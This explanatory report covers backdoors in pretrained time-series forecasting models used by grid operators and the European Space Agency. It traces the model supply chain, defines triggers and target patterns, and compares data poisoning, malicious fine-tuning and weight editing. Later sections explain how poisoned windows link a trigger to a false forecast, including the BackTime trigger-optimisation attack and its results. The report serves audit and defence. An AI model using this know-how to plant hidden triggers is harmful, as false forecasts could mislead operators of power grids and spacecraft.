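# Supply-chain backdoors in pretrained forecasting models and their detection

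## How pretrained forecasting models reach an operator

Time-series forecasting estimates future values of a measured quantity from its past values. Electricity companies forecast demand to schedule power stations, and spacecraft operators forecast power consumption and other onboard readings to plan around faults. An organisation that wanted a machine-learning forecast used to train a model on its own records. Since 2024 it has also been able to download a pretrained forecasting model, which someone else has already trained, and use it the same day. Its forecasts then depend on a chain of outsiders, any of whom could in principle plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that stays hidden until a particular pattern appears in the input.

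### Inputs, outputs and errors

Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe a competition for which they trained a European Space Agency (ESA) forecasting model on 14 years of telemetry, the readings that a spacecraft sends to the ground. They used three channels (measured variables) and averaged the readings into 10-minute steps. The model's context window, the recent data it reads before it forecasts, is 400 steps, or a little under three days. Its horizon, the number of future steps it forecasts, is also 400.

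The input is a table X with C rows (one per channel) and L columns (one per step of context). The model is a function f that turns X into a table with C rows and H columns, where H is the horizon. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The ESA model has about 12.7 million weights.

Training requires many examples of a context followed by the correct continuation. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on forecasting models, describes the usual way to get them, which is to slice the historical record into windows. In the ESA case, one window would cover 800 steps, 400 of context and 400 of continuation. The next window can start just one step later, so a record of 736,417 steps can yield about 735,600 windows, and one reading can appear in as many as 800 of them. The training program runs the model on batches of windows, measures how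 far its forecasts are from the actual values, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

A common measure of the gap is the mean absolute error (MAE), the sum of the absolute differences between forecast and outcome over all channels and steps, divided by C × H. If a one-channel model forecasts loads of 50, 52 and 55 megawatts and the true values are 51, 50 and 55, the absolute differences are 1, 2 and 0, and the MAE is 1 megawatt. Because the MAE is an average, rare failures barely change it. A model that errs by 1 megawatt in 9,999 forecasts and by 100 megawatts in one has an MAE of about 1.01 megawatts, and an operator who accepts models on their average error would see nothing wrong with it.

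### Models that need no local training

The ESA model serves one spacecraft. Similarly, grid companies have often trained a separate model for each asset, such as a transformer. Reeze and Schilders (2026), of the Dutch grid operator Alliander, describe using this approach to forecast each asset's load (the power flowing through it). A company with thousands of assets must then train, store and maintain thousands of models.

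A time-series foundation model is a large forecasting model pretrained on data from many fields and usable on new series without further training. Google introduced an early one, TimesFM, in February 2024. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Sen and Zhou, 2024) reports training it on 100 billion time points. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) reports more than a trillion for the current version, released in August 2026. Amazon publishes the Chronos models and Salesforce the Moirai models. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version trained on 36 million series. All of these models are small compared with language models. *Introducing t0-beta* (The Forecasting Company, 2026) compares leading forecasters with between 82.5 million and 2.45 billion weights, and TimesFM-3 has about 330 million.

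Operators usually keep a pretrained forecasting model's weights frozen when they use it (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*). The model gets everything specific to the operator's series through its context window. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

Jain and Sen explain how TimesFM-3 produces a forecast. The software cuts each series into patches of 32 steps and rescales them, so that series of very different magnitudes become comparable. The patches then pass through a transformer, a neural network in which each piece of the input can draw on other pieces. Layers that let a patch draw on earlier patches of its own series alternate with layers that let it draw on patches from the same time in all the other series, so a change in one series can shift the forecast for another. Blank placeholders stand in for the future values,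 and the network fills them all in a single pass. For each future step it outputs nine values, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which give the operator a range as well as a central estimate.

An operator with enough data of its own can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller dataset. AutoGluon's *Forecasting with Chronos-2*, a tutorial for Amazon's open-source forecasting library, covers forecasting with and without fine-tuning. By default, the library fine-tunes with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original weights unchanged.

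Pretrained models appeal to utilities because they can forecast load well. Hertel and Nikoltchovska (2026) tested Chronos-2 on day-ahead load forecasts for a transmission system operator, which runs a high-voltage grid. Without any training on the operator's data, Chronos-2 was competitive with a model trained on several years of that data. *Open load forecasts that beat US grid operators*, published by the developer tylergibbs1 in April 2026, describes fine-tuning Chronos-2 on seven years of US demand and temperature records. The fine-tuned model beat the grid operators' own day-ahead forecasts in six of seven major regions on data from 2025.

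### One model's route to the control room

Amazon's Chronos-2 is a convenient example because much of its path into grid software is public. Its model card, the description page that accompanies the download, lists the training data as parts of two public collections of time series, together with synthetic series. Whoever compiles or hosts a public collection can alter its values before Amazon trains the model. Amazon can inspect every series, but this may not help much because, as Lin and colleagues point out, people find tampering harder to spot in time series than in images or text. Parties further along the chain can see only the collections' names and current contents, which may differ from the data Amazon used. A variant of Chronos-2 trained only on synthetic data removes outside data suppliers from the chain, though the publisher remains.

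Amazon, as publisher, has the most control. It sets all 120 million weights and writes the loading code, which reads the weights file and runs the model. The user installs this code as a Python package, which then downloads the weights separately. Anyone can read the code and open the weights file, but the file contains only numbers, and no one can tell just by reading them how the model will respond to a given input. In practice, most recipients rely on the publisher's documentation and benchmark scores and on their own trials.

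The weights sit on Hugging Face, a website where anyone with an account can publish models. Amazon's model card there showed about 37 million downloads in one month of mid-2026, though many of these were probably automated repeat downloads. At this stage, anyone who controls the publishing account or runs the site could swap the file. A user's program requests a model by name and, optionally, by version. An example in Unit8's *Chronos-2 Foundation Model*, a guide to the forecasting library Darts, leaves the version unset, so the program normally gets the current one. The example is described as using the variant trained on synthetic data, but its code names a different, smaller variant, so the program loads that one.

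Third parties then rework the model and publish the results, often on the same site. For *Chronos-2, fully fine-tuned* (2026), a student group at TU Darmstadt retrained the whole model on electricity-style load data. That rewrote every weight and produced a file of 455.8 MiB, where an adapter would have taken 4.6 MiB. An adapter published separately at least shows the recipient which part is new. OpenMHC, a benchmark project for wearable health sensors, merged its adapter into the base model and published one complete file, so a recipient would need the exact original to work out what had changed. The standard loader cannot read *chronos 2 int8 torchao*, a compressed copy, so users have to run a script from the uploader's own repository, which gives the uploader control of the loading code as well.

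The version closest to use on a power grid comes from OpenSTEF, an open-source project that makes short-term forecasting software for energy companies. In June 2026 the project converted Amazon's model to ONNX, a format that stores the weights and the sequence of calculations to perform on them. One of the files reads 60 days of quarter-hourly data for a target series and three related series, and forecasts the next seven days. OpenSTEF's *chronos-2 ONNX checkpoints* (2026) states that the project did not retrain the weights but rewrote a few operations the conversion tool could not handle. When the project compared the converted files' outputs with the original model's on representative inputs, the largest deviation was around 0.00002 for the full-precision files and 0.70 for a compressed one.

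This is more documentation than most republished models carry, but the developers entered the version of Amazon's model as "unknown", even though they recorded the exact version of their export tool and the second at which they ran it. The comparison of outputs can show only that a conversion is faithful on ordinary inputs, and a faithful conversion of a model with a backdoor would preserve the backdoor.

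An integrator then builds the model into a working system. *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (Dai, Bader and Gysi, 2026) describes how Darts puts Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and other models behind a single interface, so a user can swap one for another with little new code. OpenSTEF 4.0, released in August 2026, can run several forecasters in parallel and weight them separately for each quantile, according to *Lf Energy launches modular OpenSTEF 4.0 forecast suite* (Salivio, 2026). The integrator therefore chooses the model file and its version, prepares the input data, and decides how much each model contributes to the final forecast.

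The control room supplies live measurements and gets back a forecast curve, perhaps with an uncertainty band. Staff can compare the curve with what happens later, but unless someone kept records, they cannot tell which model file produced it or who had handled that file. Some customers have no model weights to examine because they use the model through a hosted service. Google, for example, offers TimesFM-2.5 through a command in BigQuery, its data-warehouse service.

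Kotowski and colleagues note that spacecraft models need regular retraining or fine-tuning as conditions and mission phases change, and each round gives an attacker another opportunity. They add that auditors of an updated model may have no access to its training data, for instance when a subcontractor trained it. File formats and digital signatures can close some of these gaps.

### Where operators use learned forecasts

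Alliander is the best-documented case of machine-learned forecasts in daily operation. Large parts of the Dutch grid have no room for new connections, so the company runs OpenSTEF at thousands of locations to get more out of the existing cables. *The Value of Open Source Short-term Energy Forecasting* (2025), published by LF Energy, which hosts the project, summarises a talk by Alliander's Bart Pleiter on how the company uses the forecasts. Staff forecast overloads one or two days ahead and call on customers with flexible contracts before the peak. They also estimate the spare capacity for each hour and allot it to companies that charge electric vehicles. Alliander sends TenneT, the transmission operator, a day-ahead forecast for every coupling point. In Sweden, the company Sigholm uses OpenSTEF to plan district heating on a large scale. In 2025 LF Energy put its share at over half of the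 country's output, while in 2026 Salivio put it at about 40% of supply.

These are deployments, and the forecasts lead directly to action. However, Reeze and Schilders describe models that Alliander trained on its own assets. OpenSTEF 4.0 adds a foundation-model forecaster for meters with little or no history, but neither Salivio nor LF Energy reports that Alliander or Sigholm has put it into production.

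ESA is at an earlier stage. Kotowski and colleagues chose the N-HiTS model design for their competition because the agency's operations centre is developing telemetry forecasters with it, and they call it a candidate for operational deployment. N-HiTS is a conventional design that users train themselves, so the backdoor risk would come more from subcontractors and repeated fine-tuning than from a public download. The public evidence is weaker for traffic signals. Lin and colleagues write that several countries use forecasts to control traffic-light timing and name Google's Project Green Light as an example, but they give this only one sentence, as a reason to study attacks.

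As of December 2026, there is little evidence that utilities run time-series foundation models in live operation, and most of what exists is benchmarking. Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, tested several on data from the Texas grid and called their application to power systems "largely underexplored". Simeone (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware*, considered it an open question whether they are fit for critical uses such as demand forecasting. In October, *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) was still comparing four of them with four conventional models on day-ahead load. Licensing also slows adoption. Van Weelie (2026), in *Google releases TimesFM-3*, reported that Google restricts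 the model's public weights to non-commercial and non-production use.

A few utilities have moved towards AI forecasts from outside suppliers, mostly for weather. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (Bodnar, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a weather foundation model with 1.5 billion weights on observations from Hydro-Québec's power lines and wind farms, though this was a study and not a deployment. In September 2026 the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper announced that it was replacing its weather-forecasting system with Google-based AI tools (Reuters, *Les fournisseurs d'énergie NextEra et Santee Cooper migrent leurs systèmes existants*). The utility's finance chief said that running short of power after an unforeseen change in the weather can cost it $100,000 an hour.

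Buyers depended on forecasts they could not inspect before foundation models existed. The energy company E.ON told the LF Energy Summit (2026) that it had originally relied on vendors' "black box" forecasts, and described its move towards OpenSTEF for transformer loads. In October, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that utilities already use AI to forecast demand, but that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use across the industry. One expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did.

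## What a backdoor in a forecasting model is

A strange forecast can have many causes, so nobody can recognise a backdoor from one forecast alone. Researchers instead define it by comparing two models. Kotowski and colleagues wrote such a definition for the ESA competition, in which teams searched altered copies of one clean model for hidden triggers. If f is the clean model, g the altered one, X a context window and T the trigger, then g has a backdoor when it meets two conditions:

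- g(X) ≈ f(X), when X contains no trigger
- g(X + T) ≈ f(X) + T, when someone has added the trigger to X

In the competition, the trigger T is a table of values for three channels over 75 steps, or twelve and a half hours of telemetry. Inserting it means adding these values to the readings in some stretch of the context window. The altered model forecasts roughly what the clean model would have forecast without the trigger, plus a copy of the trigger. If the trigger is a brief dip in one channel, the forecast contains a second dip of the same shape.

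The copying is specific to this competition. An attacker can choose any target pattern, so in general the second condition is that g(X + T) is close to that pattern. Lin and colleagues, for example, used a cone shape and an upward trend.

The sign ≈ does not specify a tolerance, so someone has to set one. A clean model that responds to the trigger in the same way would also satisfy the formulas, even though nobody has planted a backdoor in it. The ESA team checked for this separately and confirmed that the clean model did not react significantly to any of the triggers.

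### Clean error and attack error

Two averages measure how well a model meets the conditions. The clean error is the mean absolute error of forecasts on inputs without a trigger, compared with what happened. The attack error is the mean absolute distance between the forecast on a triggered input and the target pattern, so a low value means the attack works.

In this invented example, a model forecasts the load at one substation, in megawatts, for the next four hours. The attacker wants the forecast to show a false peak of 20 megawatts in the last two of those hours.

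| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual load | 50 | 54 | 58 | 56 | |
| Clean model, no trigger | 51 | 54 | 57 | 57 | 0.75 (clean error) |
| Altered model, no trigger | 51 | 53 | 58 | 58 | 1.00 (clean error) |
| Target pattern | 51 | 54 | 77 | 77 | |
| Clean model, trigger added | 51 | 55 | 58 | 57 | 10.00 (attack error) |
| Altered model, trigger added | 52 | 54 | 75 | 76 | 1.00 (attack error) |

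Without the trigger, the altered model misses the actual load by 1, 1, 0 and 2 megawatts, for an average clean error of 1. With the trigger, it misses the target pattern by 1, 0, 2 and 1 megawatts, so its attack error is also 1. An operator who saw only the clean errors would see a difference of a quarter of a megawatt between the two models and would probably attribute it to chance. A real evaluation uses the same calculation but averages over many windows.

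An attack error means little without a baseline. If the attacker had wanted a false peak of only 2 megawatts, the target pattern would have been 51, 54, 59 and 59, and the clean model would have had an attack error of 1 despite having no backdoor. Lin and colleagues therefore run a clean model on the same triggered inputs and measure the difference between the two models' errors.

A high attack error can also be misleading, because a defence may raise it mainly by making the model's forecasts worse in general. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls such defences "false wins". In one of its tests on traffic data, one method for filtering the training data raised the average attack error from 17.8 to 19.2, but the clean error also rose, from 17.6 to 19.2.

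Lin and colleagues' attack on the same traffic dataset succeeded by these measures. The models they trained on poisoned data had an average clean error of 18.2, against 17.3 for models trained on clean data, and an average attack error of 17.5. The poisoned models therefore matched the attacker's target about as accurately as they forecast ordinary traffic.

### How forecasting differs from image classification

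Most research on backdoors covers classifiers, which assign an input to a category. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) illustrate the standard case with a picture of a horse that a classifier labels "dog" once someone adds a small red square. Success can be measured by counting how often the classifier gives the label the attacker chose. *Mind the Intention* (2026), a study of backdoors in forecasts for electricity distribution, lists continuous outputs as one of the difficulties that forecasting adds. The ESA model outputs 1,200 numbers at a time, and a forecast can match the target pattern more or less closely.

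The attacker can also alter only part of the forecast. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes an attack in which the target pattern affects only chosen channels and time steps, and the rest of the forecast stays accurate. Averages over all channels then understate the damage. If a false peak adds 20 megawatts at each of three substations out of ten, the average change across all ten is only 6 megawatts. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this dilution explains why several defences that evaluate a whole window at once did poorly in their tests.

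Because a context window may contain only part of a trigger, Lin and colleagues grade each window from 0 to 1. A window without the complete trigger gets 0, and any other window gets the fraction of the target pattern that is still in the future. Their triggers last 4 steps and their target patterns last 7, so a window that ends directly after the trigger gets 1, one that ends three steps later gets 4/7 (about 0.57), and one that ends seven steps later gets 0. This rule is an assumption about when a backdoor should activate, and trained models do not follow it exactly. Kotowski and colleagues found that one altered model reacted similarly to versions of its trigger shifted slightly in time, which makes the distinction between clean and triggered input less clear.

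Timing also limits the attacker. Someone who tampers with live traffic counts must choose each false value before it is due, or the true count will already have reached the forecasting system. The trigger can therefore depend only on past data, whereas someone who alters an image can use the whole image.

Finally, people can tell that an image classifier is wrong by looking at the picture. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) make this part of their definition by requiring that a picture with the trigger still belong to its original class in human eyes. A load curve with an extra bump has no such obvious interpretation. Lin and colleagues replaced human reviewers with two automatic anomaly detectors, which searched the training data for altered stretches. The detectors' AUC, a measure of how well they ranked altered stretches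 above normal ones, was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without human judgment, the definition of a backdoor in a forecasting model depends heavily on comparison with a clean model, which an operator who downloads a pretrained model often doesn't have.

### Failures that resemble a backdoor

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates backdoor poisoning from evasion. In evasion, the attacker leaves the trained model's weights as published and looks for small changes to the input readings, called adversarial perturbations, that distort a clean model's forecast. With a backdoor, the attacker has already built the attack into the weights and only needs to add the trigger to the input.

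Some model files can also contain program code that runs on the operator's computer when software loads the file. Malicious code can steal data or install other programs regardless of what the model forecasts. Security software can scan for it as it would in any other file. A backdoor consists only of weight values, so a file with no code can still contain one.

Some poisoning only makes a model worse. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an availability violation because the attacker aims to make the system less useful. Such poisoning raises the clean error, so ordinary testing has a good chance of revealing it. An attacker who plants a backdoor tries to keep the clean error low.

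Drift makes forecasts worse without an attacker, because the world changes while the model's weights stay the same, for instance when a district installs heat pumps. A reference model trained on the same old data gets worse in much the same way, whereas a backdoor makes the two models disagree. This comparison is less reliable once the operator fine-tunes the model to keep up with drift, because the updated model should then disagree with the old one. Kotowski and colleagues warn that drift, new sequences of telecommands (instructions sent to a spacecraft) and particular manoeuvres can all look like poisoning.

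### Steering a clean model

Adversarial perturbations are the hardest of these failures to tell from a backdoor, because they too can produce a forecast of the attacker's choice. Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well these perturbations work on six foundation models with their published weights. They tested the models on eight datasets, including electricity, solar power, road traffic and weather, with 128 steps of context. The simulated attacker could alter between a quarter and all of these steps, normally starting with the most recent. The maximum change to any step ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series.

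Most of the results come from two attack methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the model's weights to calculate which small change to the input has the most effect, and repeats this 300 times. SimBA doesn't need the weights. It tries random changes to the input, checks the resulting forecasts and keeps the changes that help the attack. The researchers could not use PGD on Chronos and TabPFN-TS because these models sort values into bins, which leaves no usable gradient.

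In one set of tests the attacker only wanted to make the forecast worse. The first two columns of figures below give the increase in error as a multiple of the original error, from the least to the most affected dataset. In another set the attacker wanted a particular forecast, which was the original flipped, halved, doubled or given a steady drift. The last two columns give the share of the distance to that target that the attack closed, averaged over datasets, from the least to the most successful target. A negative share means the forecast ended up further from the target than it began.

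| Model | Error increase, PGD | Error increase, SimBA | Distance closed, PGD | Distance closed, SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 | 58% to 80% | 42% to 63% |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 32% to 64% | 2% to 29% |
| Time-MoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 | −13% to 23% | 38% to 60% |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 | −76% to 45% | −40% to 14% |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 | – | −16% to 6% |
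| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 | – | 37% to 69% |

TimesFM was one of the most accurate models on clean data but by far the most fragile under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks. UniTS and Chronos were the most robust. An attacker could steer several clean models a long way towards a chosen forecast, even without seeing their weights, so a steerable forecast does not prove that a model has a backdoor.

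Attacks that aimed to shift only a quarter or half of the forecast did much worse. With PGD, TimesFM moved 27% to 47% of the way to such targets and Moirai 1% to 19%, while the other two models ended up further away. This helps auditors because planted target patterns often affect only part of a forecast. A precise, local response to one fixed pattern is therefore better evidence of a backdoor than a shift in the whole curve, though the TimesFM result means it is not conclusive.

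The study probably overstates what an attacker could do to a live system. Zhang and colleagues calculated a new perturbation for each window, but altering a live reading for one forecast also alters it for the forecasts that follow. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for this inconsistency over time and calls them impractical for manipulating real data. The tests also covered single-channel series and models that now have successors.

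Other work still suggests that the threat is real. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that attacks on state space forecasters are easy to construct without knowing the model, though it leaves attacks that steer the model towards a specific forecast to future work. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) examines TimesFM and two other forecasters in an energy market, where corrupted meter readings can bias forecasts and lead to wrong trading decisions.

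An auditor with a reference model can distinguish a backdoor from a natural weakness fairly well by giving both models the same altered input. If both forecasts go wrong in the same way, the weakness is probably common to the design. If only the suspect model responds, and the same pattern works on many different windows, a backdoor is more likely. For classifiers, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) adds that anyone can potentially exploit a natural weakness, while the backdoors it constructs need a secret key known only to the malicious trainer and associates, and a far smaller change to the input.

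### Two hard cases

Suppose that a spacecraft begins to make a new kind of manoeuvre, always twice, a day apart. Engineers fine-tune the forecasting model on recent telemetry, and it learns to expect the second manoeuvre after the first. Compared with the old model, the new one satisfies the ESA definition, because the two agree on ordinary telemetry and only the new one forecasts a repeat after a first manoeuvre. Yet the new model's forecast is correct. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2025) note in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* that an apparent trigger may be a desirable new sequence of telecommands.

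The definition fails here because it treats the clean model's forecasts as correct, and the old model hasn't learned the new manoeuvre. If the pattern has occurred before, the operator's records can show whether the forecast repeats really followed. The same check would work against an attacker who used a genuine manoeuvre as the trigger. Kotowski and colleagues describe a model that keeps predicting repeats of an event, which at worst could send a spacecraft into its protective safe mode over and over. If the pattern has never occurred in the records, people who know the spacecraft have to judge the forecast.

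Some clean foundation models also repeat patterns from their input. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, wrote a simple program that takes the last few readings, finds the closest match earlier in the context and copies whatever came next. On 135 simulated chaotic systems, it forecast more accurately than the leading foundation models they tested. The original Chronos often uses the same strategy, which can fail. In an example from *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), Chronos copied an earlier rising stretch when the signal was due to fall. The altered ESA models also repeat their input when they shouldn't. However, a model that parrots will copy many kinds of patterns, while a backdoor responds to one shape and close variants of it, so an auditor can insert other shapes of similar size and check whether the model repeats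 those too.

The second case is a harmful response that a model learned from data that nobody tampered with. For example, technicians might always disconnect a substation's meter shortly before a planned shutdown, which freezes its reading. A model trained on these records may learn that a frozen reading means the load is about to drop to zero. When the meter later freezes because of a fault, the model forecasts zero load even though demand is high. Nobody planted this response, but an attacker who discovered it could use it.

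Classifiers often contain such accidents. Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained image and text models from the internet and found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. In one text model, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the film reviews they tested. They attribute the problem mainly to the composition of the training data.

Khaddaj and colleagues go further and argue that, without assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto correctly labelled pictures of cats in a training set, which made the classifier more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared. Every picture and label was plausible. The counts from image and text models may not apply to forecasting, but the argument should, since forecasting models also learn from the regularities in their data.

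### Whether intent matters

Tao and colleagues leave intent out of their definition. They require that the model be accurate on normal inputs, that a single trigger cause wrong answers on most inputs, and that people still recognize the input as what it was before the trigger was added. They treat planted and natural cases alike because an attacker can exploit both. This seems right for an operator deciding whether to run a model, because the frozen meter would cause the same false forecast whether or not someone had arranged it.

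It makes sense to reserve the word "backdoor" for behaviour that someone planted deliberately, because it implies that somebody with access to the data, the training or the model file is hostile. An operator who finds a backdoor should therefore look for further triggers and distrust other models from the same source, whereas an accidental flaw calls for better data and more training.

A model's weights can't show whether its training data was corrupted deliberately, because the same corrupted records, used in the same training run, produce the same weights whether an attacker or a faulty logger wrote them. An auditor can test whether a certain pattern changes the forecast, how consistently it does so, whether a reference model responds too, and whether the forecast contradicts recorded outcomes. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a log of who replaced a file, or training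 data in which identical patterns recur at suspiciously regular intervals.

The ESA team divides the work in a similar way, using technical methods to recover the suspected trigger and then having spacecraft experts judge whether it is adversarial. As a control, the organisers fine-tuned one of the competition's 45 supposedly altered models on clean data only, and many teams puzzled over it, looking for a trigger that did not exist. An auditor who does find a harmful response can reject the model for that reason alone and leave investigators to determine who caused it.

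## How a backdoor gets into the weights

An attacker can poison data that someone else will train on, fine-tune clean weights and republish them, or edit the numbers in a weights file directly. Each route requires different access, so different people in the supply chain can use each one.

### Three kinds of access

To poison a model, an attacker only needs to be able to alter some of its training data. The attacker changes readings in a dataset and waits for a developer to train on it. *Beyond Immediate Activation* assumes an attacker of this kind, who has the whole training set but doesn't know the victim model's design, training algorithm or settings.

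To fine-tune and republish a model, the attacker needs a copy of the clean weights, a computer to train on and a place where others will download the result. The attacker controls both the training data and the procedure, and can check that the backdoor works before publishing the model. The organisers of the ESA competition made their altered models by fine-tuning a clean one. Outsourced training gives an attacker similar control. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer who uploads data, a model design and training settings to a platform that the attacker runs. The attacker can change the data and the procedure but not the design, which the customer can inspect.

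Direct editing requires only the weights file. Many units in a neural network take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it on only if it exceeds a threshold. In principle, an attacker could make one unit's weights match the shape of the trigger, set its threshold above any sum that ordinary readings produce, and connect it to the outputs so that it adds the target pattern. This would be hard to do by hand in a model with many layers. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022), a study of classifiers, mentions attacks that modify a model's parameters or structure directly, but its own attacks use poisoned data.

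| Route | What the attacker must have | What the attacker can do without | Who has this access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning data | Write access to some training data | The model and any control over training | Data suppliers, hosts of public collections |
| Fine-tuning and republishing | Clean weights, computing power, a way to distribute the result | The original training data | Publishers, republishers, training contractors |
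| Editing weights | Write access to the weights file | Training data and a training run | Anyone who stores, converts or forwards the file |

All the forecasting attacks described below use poisoned data, and one also changes the training procedure.

### Why ordinary training links the trigger to the target

In the classic attack on an image classifier, the attacker alters a picture and changes its label. A forecasting model has no separate labels, because the same series supplies both the context and the correct continuation. Lin and colleagues instead overwrite a short stretch of the series with the trigger and the stretch directly after it with the target pattern. The training program then slices the series into windows as usual. With a 4-step trigger and a 7-step target pattern, each poisoned stretch produces seven windows that have the whole trigger in the context and at least part of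 the target pattern in the continuation.

The program cannot detect that these windows are false, so it adjusts the weights to forecast them well, like all the others. It also learns them quickly. In a test on weather data, Nguyen and colleagues found that the error on poisoned windows fell to about the same level as the error on clean ones within the first few passes through the training data.

A few false windows can outweigh thousands of genuine ones. Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a theorem about kernel regression, a simpler forecasting method that they use to approximate a neural network. Kernel regression compares a new window x with every training window and forecasts a weighted average of the training windows' continuations. Each training window z gets the weight exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), where ‖x − z‖ is the distance between the two windows and γ sets how fast the weight falls with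 distance. Training windows that look like x therefore count for far more than the rest.

Let ŷ(x) be the forecast for a triggered window x, and A(x) the forecast that the attacker wants. The theorem states that

‖ŷ(x) − A(x)‖ ≤ (N_c · M · ε) / (N_p · exp(−γσ²)) + K · σ

N_p is the number of poisoned training windows, and N_c is the number of other training windows. M is the largest distance from A(x) to any of the other windows' continuations, and ε is the largest weight any of those windows receives. σ² is the average squared distance between x and the poisoned windows, so it is small when they closely resemble x. K limits how fast the attacker's target changes from one window to another. The target has to change a little because its pattern starts from the last reading before the trigger.

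In the proof, each of the N_c unpoisoned windows has a weight of at most ε and a continuation at most M away from A(x), so together they can pull the weighted sum away from A(x) by at most N_c · M · ε. The poisoned windows have a combined weight of at least N_p · exp(−γσ²). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the first term of the bound. The second term accounts for the small differences between the poisoned windows' targets.

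For example, suppose a training set has 970 ordinary windows and 30 poisoned ones, all 12 steps long and rescaled to the same mean and spread, and that γ is 1. Each poisoned window has a correlation of 0.98 with the new triggered window, while each ordinary window has a correlation of at most 0.67. These correlations correspond to squared distances of 0.48 and 7.92, so each poisoned window gets a weight of about 0.62 and each ordinary one at most about 0.0004. The 30 poisoned windows then account for at least 98% of the total weight, and the first term of the bound is about 2% of M. If the poisoned windows had correlations of 0.83 with the triggered one, the first term would rise to about 70% of M, and the bound would guarantee very little.

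So a backdoor can work with few poisoned windows if they resemble one another and differ from nearly all the other data. The theorem only gives an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show that an attack must fail when the poisoned windows differ from one another. It also covers only kernel regression on a single channel, and real networks can behave differently.

Still, experiments fit the explanation. In the weather data, Nguyen and colleagues found that poisoned windows were unusually close to their nearest neighbours, though only in the attacked channels. They also simulated an attacker who made the poisoned windows less alike. The attack became slightly weaker on traffic data, where the average attack error rose from 14.2 to 15.3 and the clean error from 17.6 to 18.8. But this attacker also changed another feature of the poisoned data, so we can't tell how much of the weakening came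 from the greater variety.

### BackTime, the first attack on multivariate forecasting

Lin and colleagues introduced BackTime in 2024 as the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several channels at once. Its objective has two levels. At the lower level, a developer trains a model on the poisoned data as usual, to make its forecasts as accurate as possible. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the trigger that, within a size limit, brings the trained model's forecasts closest to the target pattern.

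Finding the best trigger exactly would require training a new model for every candidate trigger. BackTime instead trains its own stand-in model and alternates between improving that model and improving the trigger. The attacker therefore doesn't need the victim's model, but the trigger has to work on a model design it was not built for.

The main traffic dataset, PEMS03, has 358 road sensors that report every five minutes. The models read 12 steps, or one hour, and forecast the next 12. The attacker poisoned 3% of timestamps and 30% of channels. The 3% includes only the timestamps where a target pattern begins. Each comes with 11 false readings per affected channel, 4 for the trigger and 7 for the pattern. If none of them overlap, the attacker has rewritten about a third of the record in those channels and about a tenth of the whole training set. This attacker is much stronger than one who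 could change only a few readings. The attack still worked when Lin and colleagues halved the share of poisoned timestamps to 1.5%.

The table gives their results, averaged over three forecasting models. The "random trigger" column is for models trained on data with a randomly generated trigger instead of an optimised one.

| Dataset | Clean error, clean model | Clean error, BackTime | Attack error, clean model (no trigger) | Attack error, random trigger | Attack error, BackTime |
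|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 (transformers) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

On PEMS03, the attack error fell from 35.62 for the clean model to 17.52. Lin and colleagues calculated the clean model's error on inputs without a trigger, so 35.62 measures how far the target pattern is from an ordinary forecast, not how a clean model would react to the trigger.

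The random trigger brought the average attack error on PEMS03 down to 21.99, so much of the effect comes from repeating the same pattern before the same outcome rather than from BackTime's optimisation. The results differed widely between models, though. On FEDformer, the random trigger reached 15.70, close to BackTime's 14.05. On TimesNet, it reached 29.30, no better than the clean model's 28.63, whereas BackTime reached 20.83.

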